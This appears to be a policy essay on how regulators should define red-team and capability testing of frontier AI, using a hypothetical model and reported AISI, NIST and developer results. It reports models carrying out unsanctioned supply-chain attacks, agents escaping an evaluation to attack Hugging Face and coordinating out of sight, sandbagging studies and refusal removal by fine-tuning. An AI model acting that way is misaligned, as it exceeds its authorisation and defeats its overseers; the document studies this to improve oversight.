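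The three petty criminals would be unaffected, because none of the 400 requests splits a job across separate accounts, as they did. Adding split requests to the list would help only until the criminals found another method. A developer could also train Heron on the published list, which would raise its score without making it much harder to misuse. Keeping the list secret would prevent this, but outsiders then couldn't check it. Even a secret list is fixed, whereas a red team changes its approach when a model refuses, which is the main reason to employ one.

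Article 55 asks for both standardised protocols and adversarial testing. So far, official work on common methods has mostly covered standardised tests. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft of AI 800-2, written by the agency's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models. The draft covers how to choose a benchmark, run it, and analyse and report the results. NIST acknowledges that such tests "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives" and expects to publish voluntary guidelines on other types later. Comments closed on 31 March and included Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), in which researchers put forward their findings on how reliably AI agents perform. AI 800-3, in which NIST proposes a way to measure the uncertainty in benchmark scores, also concerns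 fixed tests.

In July 2026 NAAIMES, an international network of government AI institutes, published its own guidance on evaluations. The network excluded "safeguard or red-team testing" from the document's scope, even where testers can automate it (NAAIMES, 2026). It also excluded tests of AI agents, for which it pointed readers to AI 800-2 among other sources, but it had no equivalent government manual to recommend for red-teaming.

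### The standing of NIST's documents

AI 600-1 is the only final document among the three from NIST that a drafter is most likely to use. It is a companion to NIST's general framework for managing AI risk. NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces New Guidance, Tools* describes it as a list of 12 risks, with just over 200 actions that developers can take. The risks range from easier cyberattacks to hate speech and invented facts. NIST published the final version in July 2024, on the same day as the first draft of AI 800-1, its guidance on misuse. If Order 14110 had survived, somebody would have had to decide whether AI 600-1 was enough to end the interim reporting period or whether companies should wait for AI 800-1.

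The executive order behind AI 800-1 was rescinded in January 2025, just after the second draft appeared. The comment period announced in NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* was still due to run until 15 March. The draft also cites other authority, including the National AI Initiative Act, so the rescission did not by itself end the project. AI 800-1 was still a draft in March 2026, according to an update to Werner's post. AI 800-2 was also a draft when it went out for comment in January 2026.

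None of the three is binding by its own terms. The proposed Commerce rule of 2024 left out the order's reference to NIST's guidance, and neither Article 55 nor the Code's appendix on evaluations mentions NIST. A regulator could still adopt parts of AI 800-1, and the list of what to record about a red team would need almost no changes. The recommendations on effort would need figures first, because neither a developer nor an inspector can show whether the developer "maximized" anything.

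## Stating the risk question and the exact system tested

A rule that told Heron's developer only to "test for cyber risk" would leave the developer to pick the risk. The developer could test whether Heron writes convincing scam emails or whether it can take over a power company's network unaided, and a report on either would comply. The developer could also pick which version of Heron to test. Guidance needs to settle both choices before testing starts, because either one can turn a worrying result into a reassuring one.

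### From "cyber risk" to a question that a test can answer

NIST's 2025 draft recommends that a threat profile identify the actor, the chain of tasks that leads to the harm, how the model's abilities bear on each task, and the harm itself. Heron's profile covers most of this by describing three petty criminals with little skill who have two weeks to get into a hospital's payroll system. It still lacks a threshold for how often they would have to succeed to warrant concern.

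GovAI's *Response to the RFI Related to NIST's Assignments Under the Executive Order* recommended that developers identify in advance which evaluation results would indicate an unacceptable risk if no further safeguards were added. Otherwise, a developer that sees a score of 30% can easily find reasons to set the threshold at 40%.

With a threshold added, "test for cyber risk" becomes: can three people with no training in hacking, each with a paid Heron account, get into a hospital's payroll system within two weeks in more than one campaign out of ten? Testers could build a copy of the system and find out. But the question still allows two reasonable versions:

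- The criminals buy the payroll software that the hospital uses, attack their own copy at home until something works, and then use it on the hospital.
- The criminals attack the hospital's live network, where security staff lock them out after the third failed attempt.

Suppose each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success. At home the criminals have time for 200 attempts, and the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.98^200, or about 98%. On the live network they get three attempts, and the chance is 1 − 0.98^3, or about 6%. With the threshold at 10%, the risk is too high in the first version but not in the second, although Heron is equally capable in both.

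In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI estimated that the larger of the company's two gpt-oss models, which anyone can download, would need 367 tries per problem to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking puzzles. They thought a well-resourced attacker could feasibly make that many tries when searching published code for weaknesses offline. But on a live system, needing that many tries would probably deter anyone who hoped to stay undetected.

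An appendix to NIST's draft lists the details that a question about cyber misuse should specify, including whether a person works with the model or it works alone, whether it can make many attempts, which defences it faces, and how well it must perform. The difficulty of the target also matters. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, reports tests of two OpenAI models on real, off-the-shelf software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for GPT-6 Astra on easy challenges, but only from 15% to 30% on medium ones. A regulator using a 50% threshold would have flagged Astra on the easy challenges but cleared it on the medium ones.

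A result from 1 December 2026 shows how much a red-team finding can depend on the defences in place. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, hardened it, and planted no weakness in it. GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra took it over in every run they completed, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The network had automated protection but no security staff, so the test leaves open whether the models could take over the same network if a competent security team were defending it. An official of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre made the same point in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

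The attacker's budget would also have changed the answer. An attacker with one day and $200 would usually have run out of both using GPT-6 Astra, whose median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run, at 15.4 hours and $168, would have stayed within both limits. A fault in the network's router also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, because they could reach protected systems without first breaking into the outward-facing ones. The attacker in the test therefore differed slightly from the one in the threat model, and AISI was right to report the difference.

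Regulators could write the threat profiles themselves or leave this to developers. NIST's appendix on chemical and biological misuse offers three sample non-state actors: an organised violent group with some funding, an individual with advanced scientific training, and a lone actor or small group with little expertise. If every developer had to test against the same three, their results would be easier to compare, and no developer could comply by considering only unskilled actors. But a fixed list goes out of date, and some of what governments know about real groups is secret. The best compromise seems to be a short compulsory list, to which each developer adds whatever its own model makes newly possible.

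The list should probably include users who mean no harm. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) expects well-intentioned accidents to make up a significant share of misuse cases, for instance when a model gives a researcher instructions for a supposedly harmless substance that turns out to be toxic. NIST's draft says only that developers "may also consider" such users. A red team that plays criminals is unlikely to find such failures, since its members already know they are asking for something dangerous.

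### Which Heron?

Once the question is fixed, the report has to identify the system that was put to it. "Heron" could mean any of several dozen combinations of model, instructions and software, so a report should record at least the following:

- The checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the model from one point in its training. Wallace and colleagues tested a near-final checkpoint of gpt-oss and warn that their numbers are not exactly comparable with those OpenAI published for the released version.
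- The system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a user's first message) and the instructions for the task. In an earlier AISI test, GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions over the internet. The prompt had listed which systems were in scope but, as OpenAI recounts, had not explained how the model could use its internet access.
- The tools, such as a web browser or a program for running code, and any limits on them.
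- The safeguards, each listed separately. A developer can disconnect the filters around a model and still have a model that refuses, because the refusals come from its training.
- The type of account. OpenAI makes Astra refuse a broader range of risky cyber requests from accounts that it rates as higher risk, so two customers could send the same request and get different answers.

Without such a record, outsiders cannot settle a disagreement between a developer and a tester about a result. After the Zero Energy test, OpenAI said that AISI had used a pre-release version and that the model on sale had stricter safeguards, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. Both statements can be true without casting doubt on the result, because AISI was measuring what the model could do with its safeguards disabled.

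### Why one result is not enough

When a model refuses a task, testers don't learn whether it could have done it. In one test, Wallace and colleagues gave gpt-oss written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released version scored zero because it refused to answer, a result that could be mistaken for a lack of useful knowledge. After the researchers trained away the refusals and gave the model extra training in biology, it scored above the expert baseline of about 20%.

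In other subjects, safeguards may not lower the score at all. The original gpt-oss never refused in the hacking tests, so removing its refusals could not reveal any further ability. Because the effect varies by subject, a regulator can't apply a standard correction to scores measured with safeguards on, and a capability evaluation needs a model with safeguards off.

Testers need the deployed system to test its safeguards, since they can't judge a filter that is disconnected. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber "jailbreaks", which are prompts designed to get a model to help despite its safety training, while GPT-5.6 Sol refuses 59%. Astra is safer by this measure alone, but much more dangerous judged only by Zero Energy, where Sol failed every time. An official deciding on Astra's release would need both results, since one request that gets past Astra's safeguards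 could be more useful to a criminal than several that get past Sol's.

A report that gives only the score with safeguards off overstates what a paying user can do today. The refusal rate alone doesn't show what would happen if someone stole the weights or found a new way past the filters.

### The 29.2% figure for GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, AISI published a result that readers could easily mistake for either kind of test. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), AISI gave the model difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulation and checked whether it attacked anything outside its assignment. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker plants malicious code in software that other people will install. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), the pre-release Astra completed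 one in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. AISI had switched off Astra's cyber classifiers, the filters meant to block this activity.

Nobody had asked Astra for these attacks. The 29.2% therefore shows how often the model overstepped its assignment in one simulated setting, and AISI thinks that signs of the simulation may have driven some of the behaviour. The figure does not measure how often Astra would obey a criminal, or how often it could carry out such an attack if it tried, since a model that could succeed every time might score 29.2% or zero.

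The 29.2% and OpenAI's 91.5% refusal rate also come from different tests, so they can't be compared as results with safeguards off and on. The public version of Astra refuses most requests for advanced hacking help, but the refusal rate comes from a test in which someone asks for forbidden help. In AISI's simulation, the user's request was legitimate. AISI notes that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block attacks like those in the simulation. Testers would have to rerun it with the classifiers on to find out how many attacks the safeguards would stop.

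Smaller details of the set-up also affected Astra's behaviour. Astra often asked for permission before attacking. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval. After AISI reworded the instructions to limit the assignment explicitly to certain local systems, Astra still completed attacks on simulated internet targets, but only occasionally. A report that gave the 29.2% figure without the wording of the instructions and the automated reply would omit two likely influences on it.

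OpenAI's own tests ranked the two models in the opposite order. Its deployment simulation produced 34 flags for serious misbehaviour by Astra across 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for Sol, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than Sol to take destructive actions in realistic browsing and office settings. Both rankings may well be correct, since Astra could behave better than Sol in ordinary work and worse when it is stuck on a hard hacking problem with its filters off. Anyone who calls one model "better aligned" therefore needs to specify the setting.

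### When users can remove the safeguards

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't keep its safeguards in place, because users can train the refusals away and run the model without a filter. Sometimes they don't even need to modify the model. The Decoder reported that AISI found DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model, occasionally refused hacking-related tasks but complied when testers tried again. For an open-weight model, the system to test is therefore whatever an attacker could make from the release. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) calls for testing "a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model".

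Wallace and colleagues started from an unusually complete threat model. Their attacker has technical expertise, can collect specialised training data, and can spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing, but cannot build a comparable model from scratch. To imitate this attacker, they first trained gpt-oss further, rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none. They then trained it to answer biology questions using a web browser and, separately, to solve hacking puzzles from a set of 264.

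They compared the results with o3, an OpenAI model the company had judged below its "High" threshold for dangerous capability. In biology, the modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's tests and did worse on the others. In hacking, it scored below o3 on every test, and without hints it solved none of the simulated networks. OpenAI's safety advisory group concluded that even this attacker could not raise the model to "High", and the company released it.

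The study is a good pattern for guidance, although calling it "worst case" is an overstatement. The researchers used fairly basic harnesses and little training data, and they did not try to restore the hazardous biology that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Real attackers can spend years on this work, and the developer can't recall the weights. Fine-tuning may also undo the filtering. In October 2026, AISI reported that this safeguard was effective in open-weight protein models but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning".

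OpenAI also argued that releasing gpt-oss would add little danger because other open-weight models already scored at or near its level on most of the biology tests. This comparison is fair but limited, and the researchers admit that they underestimated the other models by not giving them the same hostile training. But if every developer reasons this way, a series of small steps could carry open models past a dangerous level without any one release seeming responsible, as Wallace and colleagues warn. The baseline is also rising quickly. In 2026, AISI found that the open-weight GLM-5.2 performed about as well on a set of short hacking tasks as the best models released four months before it. Guidance should therefore require an absolute threshold as well as a comparison with other models.

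Few companies can spend a million dollars attacking their own model. But most of the gains in biology came from removing the model's refusals and giving it a browser, so a cheaper study with only those two steps would have found much of the effect. A regulator could require those two steps before any large open-weight release, and require the expensive specialised training only for models that come close to the threshold.

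### When to test again

Developers usually change a system after testing it, so guidance has to specify which changes make an old result unusable. The list should be long enough that companies don't rely on outdated reports, but not so long that they spend their testing budgets on trivial updates.

The case for requiring retesting is strongest after further training, which took gpt-oss from zero to above the expert baseline on the biological threat questions. But developers retrain their models often, sometimes to fix a security hole, and a month of outside testing each time would delay the fix. Much of that training also changes little. Even training aimed at professional hacking puzzles hardly changed gpt-oss's scores on them. A reasonable rule would require a short set of capability and safeguard tests after every update, and the full assessment if those scores shift or if the new training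 covered a dangerous subject.

The case for retesting after a model gets new tools is more mixed. The browser helped gpt-oss in biology, but in the hacking tests the model did not try to browse 74% of the time, and browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time. Customers also connect tools the developer has never seen, and no developer can test them all. It would be more practical to retest when a model gains a new kind of ability, such as running code, reaching the open internet or controlling laboratory equipment.

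A larger token budget can justify a new test even though the model itself hasn't changed. AISI has found that raising the limit on computing changes measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks that models can solve. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, about 29 times AISI's per-attempt limit for its short hacking tasks earlier in the year. A test of Zero Energy that stopped at the lower limit would have ended long before a typical success. A developer can avoid most repeat tests by using a generous budget the first time, since it then needs a new test only when it starts selling longer runs than it tested.

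Internal use before release is the most contentious trigger for testing. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI agents broke out of an internal cybersecurity evaluation and attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Hundreds of them coordinated through a message board the company didn't know about, according to CADE's *OpenAI limits new Astra model after classifying cyber risk as critical*. A duty to test before public release would have come too late, and so would the government's access under Order 14409, which covers at most the last 30 days before trusted partners receive a model. NIST and GovAI recommend testing during development as well.

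An unfinished model may change every day, and staff have to use it to test it, so a rule of "no internal use before testing" would be impossible to follow. The rule also might not have prevented the July attack, which began in a test. A workable rule would require testing before the developer first lets a model act for long periods without supervision or reach systems outside a sealed environment. For Heron, that would mean evaluating its capabilities inside the sealed environment before any employee leaves it running overnight with access to the company's network.

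## How hard the testers must try, and how to compare models fairly

An evaluation of Heron in a sealed environment shows only what the testers managed to get it to do. Three more weeks of work raised its score from 30% to 55%, and a criminal with more money or better ideas might raise it further. The elicitation gap is the difference between the score testers measured and the score a determined user could reach. If such a user could get Heron to break into 28 of the 40 practice networks, or 70%, the gap is 40 percentage points for the first score and 15 for the second.

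Nobody can measure this gap directly, because nobody knows the best achievable result. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, distinguish between exhibiting an ability, which means doing well on typical inputs, and possessing it, which means that some reasonable prompt would bring it out. It is hard to prove that a model lacks an ability, because testers may have missed a better prompt. A capability score is therefore a minimum, and it means little without an account of how the testers got it. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic research on AI capabilities, calls a score without such an account "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

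### Seven ways to raise a score

The table covers Heron from its first attempt to 28 networks. The figures are invented, but the last column could go into guidance almost unchanged.

| What the testers add | Networks broken into, of 40 | Extra cost | What the report should record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: plain instructions and a command line | 9 | None | The instructions |
| Better prompts | 12 | Two days of work | The final wording, and how many versions the testers tried |
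| More tools | 14 | One week of engineering | Each tool and its limits |
| A better harness | 16 | Two weeks of engineering | How the harness handles memory and planning, and who tuned it for how long |
| A larger token budget | 19 | $2,000 in computing | The limit per attempt, and how many attempts ran into it |
| Repeated attempts | 22 | $3,000 in computing | The number of attempts, what Heron learned after each failure, and which attempt counted |
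| Expert help | 25 | 60 hours of a specialist's time | The specialist's qualifications, and every hint |
| Further training | 28 | $45,000 in computing and data | The data, the method, and scores before and after |

The order in which testers add methods affects the gain measured for each one. If the testers had let Heron retry before they raised its token budget, the retries might have added five networks instead of three. To credit a gain to one method, testers have to remove that method from the full package and run the test again.

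Prompting takes the fewest resources, but testers have no systematic way to find the best prompt. For example, few testers would think to check whether a model gives worse answers to users who introduce themselves as uneducated, but Greenblatt and colleagues cite an earlier finding that some language models did.

Repeated attempts can raise a model's success rate a lot. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study led by researchers at AISI, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let models submit up to 999 answers to the same problem. From the first submission to the last, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose by 6 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and by 17 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam was 25 points when models were told that an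 answer was wrong and 9 points when they were not.

Whether testers should give such feedback depends on the threat model. The three petty criminals would see at once whether they had got into the payroll system, so Heron's testers should give Heron that feedback too. But someone following Heron's instructions for making a poison might learn of a mistake only when it was too late to fix, so correcting Heron after every wrong answer would overstate the danger. Results also depend on the scoring rule. McFadyen and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any submission was right, and scores on most of their benchmarks fell when they counted only the first or last submission.

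Expert help is harder to interpret. If a specialist notices that Heron has misread an error message and points it back to the right machine, the result on the 25 networks depends partly on help that the petty criminals don't have. The report should give the score with and without the hints.

Further training costs the most, and outside testers and attackers can do it only with the developer's permission or a copy of the weights. If the developer will neither publish Heron's weights nor sell access to training, the 70% figure may apply only to attackers who steal the weights. The report should still include the figure and state that limit.

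### One model, two harnesses, 62.7% and 99.9%

The clearest recent example of what a harness can do comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. People can solve all of them. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, published two sets of scores for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* on the day in September 2026 that OpenAI began to release the model. Each set used a different harness. Within each set, Astra ran at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model works through a problem before it acts. The table shows four of these levels.

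| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% for $48,090 | 98.4% for $19,285 |
| None | 35.2% for $49,791 | 96.7% for $23,457 |

The two harnesses differ mainly in what Astra retains between moves. In the standard harness, it keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves Astra's private reasoning and summarises long conversations, using features OpenAI built for its own models. Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with no reasoning effort than in the standard harness with maximum effort.

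Five weeks earlier, OpenAI had complained about the benchmark's harness in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Two OpenAI staff members were puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly at simple games. They found that the official harness threw away the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, so Sol had to work out each game afresh at every turn. When they kept the reasoning and summarised the history, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much output. They argue that tests should use these settings because customers do.

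ARC Prize defends the standard harness on different grounds. The harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface, so scores are comparable, and ARC Prize thinks a truly general intelligence ought to manage without special help. It has decided to publish both results from now on, clearly labeled.

Despite the labels, many readers saw Astra's 99.9% compared with Sol's 7.8%, although Astra had run in the adapter and Sol in the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the outlet's launch coverage made this comparison without a warning. The fair comparison, with both models in the standard harness, was 62.7% to 7.8%, still a very large improvement.

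Requiring a minimum amount of spending is a risky way to make testers try hard, because a more expensive run can score lower. In the standard harness, Astra's cheapest run got its best score, and its most expensive run scored little more than half as high. A developer could meet a $40,000 minimum with a score of 35%.

The two memory settings that added 37 points on puzzle games may also matter in tests of hacking, because a long attack requires a model to remember what it has tried. AISI added a similar summarising tool so that models could use very large token budgets. Nobody has shown that the gain on a hacking test would be as large.

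### How much the harness matters elsewhere

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested five models with three harnesses on the same 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of web research and file-reading tasks for AI assistants. One harness let the model alternate between thinking and acting in a single loop. Another divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third made the model write a complete plan before using any tools. On the harder questions, the choice of harness moved Claude Opus 4.7's score by 28 points and GPT-5.5's by only 6. Starace had predicted that the most capable models would depend least on the harness, but the results contradicted this.

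The 28-point gap leaves out runs that a software fault spoiled, and it shrinks to 14 points if those runs count as failures. The single-loop harness also had different web tools from the other two, so some of the gap may come from the tools.

METR's results point the other way. METR (2026) tested whether its simple, general harnesses led it to underestimate models by trying two products that developers had built around their own models, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. It measured each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Claude Opus 4.5 did about equally well in Claude Code and in METR's harness. GPT-5 did slightly worse in Codex, though the difference was not statistically significant. It ended many runs by offering further help, although there was no user to reply. METR's adaptations of both products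 were still rough, and nobody checked on the work during the tests, as most customers of these products do.

Even a neutral tester's choice between two reasonable harnesses can favour one developer's model. In preliminary runs described in a footnote to METR's post, Opus 4.5 did better in one of METR's two general harnesses and GPT-5 did better in the other. This may be more useful to a regulator than the post's main result.

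Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found this on a larger scale in data from a public leaderboard that runs 18 models in more than one harness. On most of the benchmarks, changing the harness substantially changed how the models ranked. In the most extreme cases, it cut the cost of reaching the same accuracy by a factor of about 100. Most of the alternative harnesses in their data were each made for one benchmark and may do less well on anything else.

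The effect of a harness on a model's score ranges from almost nothing to about 80 percentage points. At low reasoning effort, Astra scored 17.5% in one harness and 98.0% in the other. Nobody can yet predict the size of this effect, so testers have to try at least two harnesses.

### What a larger token budget reveals

Testers usually cap the number of tokens a model may use on each attempt, partly to save money. Until late 2025 this did little harm in hacking tests, because models tended to get stuck early and not recover when given more tokens. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models released since November 2025 can make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Models solved about 8% of the tasks in AISI's trial only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly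 the same number of percentage points.

A cap on tokens lowers measured performance most on long tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that a model needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour-long task, and billions for a week's work. A human expert would need about 20 hours to take over The Last Ones, one of AISI's simulated company networks. No model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens, so testers who stopped at 10 million would have reported that no model could do it.

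The same research shows how the token budget could determine whether a legal requirement is applied to a model. AISI measures time horizons in hacking at an 80% success rate. For the best recent models, the horizon was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. If a law required stronger safeguards for models with a horizon of at least 8 hours, testers would find that these models met the threshold only if they used the larger budget. That budget isn't very expensive. AISI's runs at 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, so at the average price, five attempts at each of 70 tasks would cost about $3,500.

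More tokens do not always help. McFadyen and colleagues tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks and compared scores at other evaluators' typical token budget with scores at a much larger one.

| Benchmark | Typical budget, in tokens | Larger budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
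| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The gains were small for different reasons. In the two software benchmarks, the typical budget was already generous. On HealthBench, 16,000 tokens were enough for the models to come close to their best scores. AISI suspects that extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, such as by running a program or trying an exploit. A budget that suits a hacking test may therefore be wasteful for written biology questions, so guidance should let testers set a separate budget for each kind of task.

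McFadyen and colleagues also give a simple rule for deciding whether a budget was large enough. Let *y*(*B*) be the score at the full budget *B*, and *y*(*B*/2) the score at half of it. The rate of improvement at the end of the test is then

*g* = (*y*(*B*) − *y*(*B*/2)) / log₁₀ 2

in points per tenfold increase in budget. They count growth as weak if *g* is below 1. Suppose Heron had broken into 21 networks (52.5%) when it had used half of its budget and 22 (55%) at the end. Then *g* = 2.5 / 0.301, or about 8 points per tenfold increase. Heron was still improving when the testers stopped, and the 55% is too low. (With only 40 networks, a difference of one could easily be luck, so the testers would want to repeat the runs before relying on it.)

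A low value of *g* does not prove that the model has reached its limit. On The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off because it had apparently got as far as it could, but Claude Mythos Preview, a much stronger model, did so because it had completed most of the 32 steps and had few left to gain. A model can also level off because a bad harness makes it forget what it has learned. Testers can use the formula to find out whether more tokens would have helped in this harness, but not how the model would perform in a better one.

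### Tests in which the researchers know the answer

Nobody can check how much of Heron's ability the testers found, because its true ability is unknown. Some researchers avoid this problem by hiding a known ability in a model. Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to answer well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password.

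On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, further training on one good example was often enough to restore most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because each one carries little information. The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When the researchers used a weaker model's answers, which were often wrong, performance stayed well below the true level however many they used. That is a problem for dangerous abilities that exceed human ones, because no person could write a correct example. If testers can at least recognise a good answer, they can reward the model for producing one, which recovered most of the hidden ability in many cases.

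Those were small models from 2024. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) repeated the idea with a larger model and a human opponent. One team prepared five models. Some hid an ability on certain tests, and the rest were honest but had odd habits meant to mislead. A second team of three or four people had 160 working hours to identify the ones hiding an ability, using prompts, transcripts and measurements of the models' internal activity. They classified one of the five correctly. They then had another 80 hours and could also train the models, and they classified two correctly.

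The testers were much better at recovering hidden abilities than at identifying which models had them. No prompt reliably brought out these abilities, but training on a single correct answer to a question from the test restored full performance in every model that had been hiding them. The same training sometimes improved the other models too, so a higher score was poor evidence that a model had been hiding anything. That hardly matters for a capability evaluation, since testers want the higher score whatever the reason for it. Training a model only to stop refusing did not recover the hidden abilities, and neither did training on correct answers from a different test.

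Both studies probably make recovering a hidden ability look easier than it would be with a model that had its own reasons to hide something. Taylor and colleagues warn that abilities behind a password may come out more readily, and all their models derived from a single original. They also used questions with clear right answers, which a two-week attack on a hospital doesn't have. Even so, it is fairly clear that outside testers who are only allowed to type prompts can miss an ability completely, and that one well-chosen example may be enough to reveal it. Guidance for high-stakes capability evaluations should require testers to train the model on correct examples from the test itself whenever they can write them, and should require developers to give outside testers the access to do so.

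### The same protocol for every model, or the best effort for each

Suppose a regulator has to compare Heron with a rival model, Egret. Under a fixed protocol, the testers run both in the same basic harness, with the same prompt, a small token budget and one attempt per network. Under a best-effort protocol, they do whatever they can for each model.

| | Fixed protocol | Best effort |
|---|---|---|
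| Heron | 12 networks (30%) | 22 networks (55%) |
| Egret | 16 networks (40%) | 18 networks (45%) |

Egret looks more dangerous under the fixed protocol, but Heron looks more dangerous under best effort. Egret's developer trained it to keep notes in a file, so it performs well with a basic harness. Heron depends on its private reasoning, which the basic harness deletes after each step. If the threshold for stronger safeguards is 50%, both models score below it under the fixed protocol, but Heron reaches it under best effort.

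Supporters of the fixed protocol can reply that the scores in the second column reflect the testing as well as the models. Heron's testers worked for three weeks. Perhaps Egret's testers had four days, and with three weeks they would have reached 24 networks, or 60%. Egret would then be the more dangerous model again, and it would also be over the threshold. A best-effort score always depends partly on the skill and patience of the testers, who usually work for the developer. With a fixed protocol, a regulator can repeat the test and expect a similar result.

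A fixed protocol isn't neutral either, since somebody had to choose the harness. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually gained more from a large budget, so a small shared budget tends to hide part of their lead over older ones. For its comparisons over time, AISI has used a simple harness and a cap of 2.5 million tokens, which it acknowledges understate what models can do. Without the cap, the best models succeeded so often that AISI could no longer calculate their time horizons.

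Developers' incentives also affect the choice of harness. OpenAI investigated the harness of a puzzle benchmark because a low score made its model look less capable. A low score on a test of dangerous hacking ability lets a developer release its model sooner, so few companies would investigate it. For that kind of test, the regulator or an outside tester has to object to an unsuitable harness.

Gundlach and colleagues argue that the choice of harness should depend on the purpose of the test, which seems right. Tests of how models behave in ordinary use should run in the harness that people will actually use, while tests of the most a model can do should run several harnesses and take the best result. A rule about dangerous capabilities concerns the most a model can do, so its threshold should apply to the best-effort score. Fixed protocols remain useful for tracking progress across years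 and for ranking products. According to Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, the principles in NIST's draft AI 800-2 include both comparability across models and validity in real-world use.

### Four remedies

**Testers should report both scores.** This adds little work, because the fixed protocol is the less demanding of the two. It would also expose weak testing. If Egret's best-effort score were lower than its fixed-protocol score, the testers' extra work would have made the result worse, and they should start again. METR got a slightly worse result for GPT-5 in Codex, so this can happen even with a harness from the model's own developer. Readers may pick whichever score suits them, or compare one model's best score with another's worst, as they did with Astra and Sol. A regulator can reduce this risk by stating in advance which score counts towards the threshold.

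AISI and McFadyen and colleagues want evaluators to publish a curve showing the score at every budget up to a high limit, not just one score. An official could then see whether Heron was still improving when the test ended, and what attackers with small and large budgets could each expect to achieve. In a review of ways to measure ability, METR (2026) explains why no single number from the curve is always enough. The score at a fixed budget is enough if the curve flattens early. The score at the plateau is meaningless if the curve never flattens. The budget needed to reach a chosen score is infinite for a model that never reaches it. If the curve keeps rising, the slope may be the most informative figure.

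Testers usually draw the curve from long runs, by counting how many had succeeded after each number of tokens. METR points out that this is different from giving the model a small budget and telling it the limit, since an agent that expects to work for a week will plan differently from one that expects to work for a day. The curve also applies only to the harness used. Astra's scores in the standard harness rose with reasoning effort over most of the range but never came near its scores in the adapter.

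The guidance could require testers to **match a named attacker** by putting in at least as much effort as the attacker in the threat model. The EU's Code of Practice already requires this in general terms. Heron's testers spent $5,000 on computing, and the ransomware gang could spend $50,000, ten times as much. The curve rises 8 points per tenfold increase, so the gang should reach about 63%. But that assumes the gang would spend its money on longer runs of the same kind. If it could train the model instead, it could reach the 70% in the table. Testers therefore have to consider which methods the attacker's money would buy as well as the amount.

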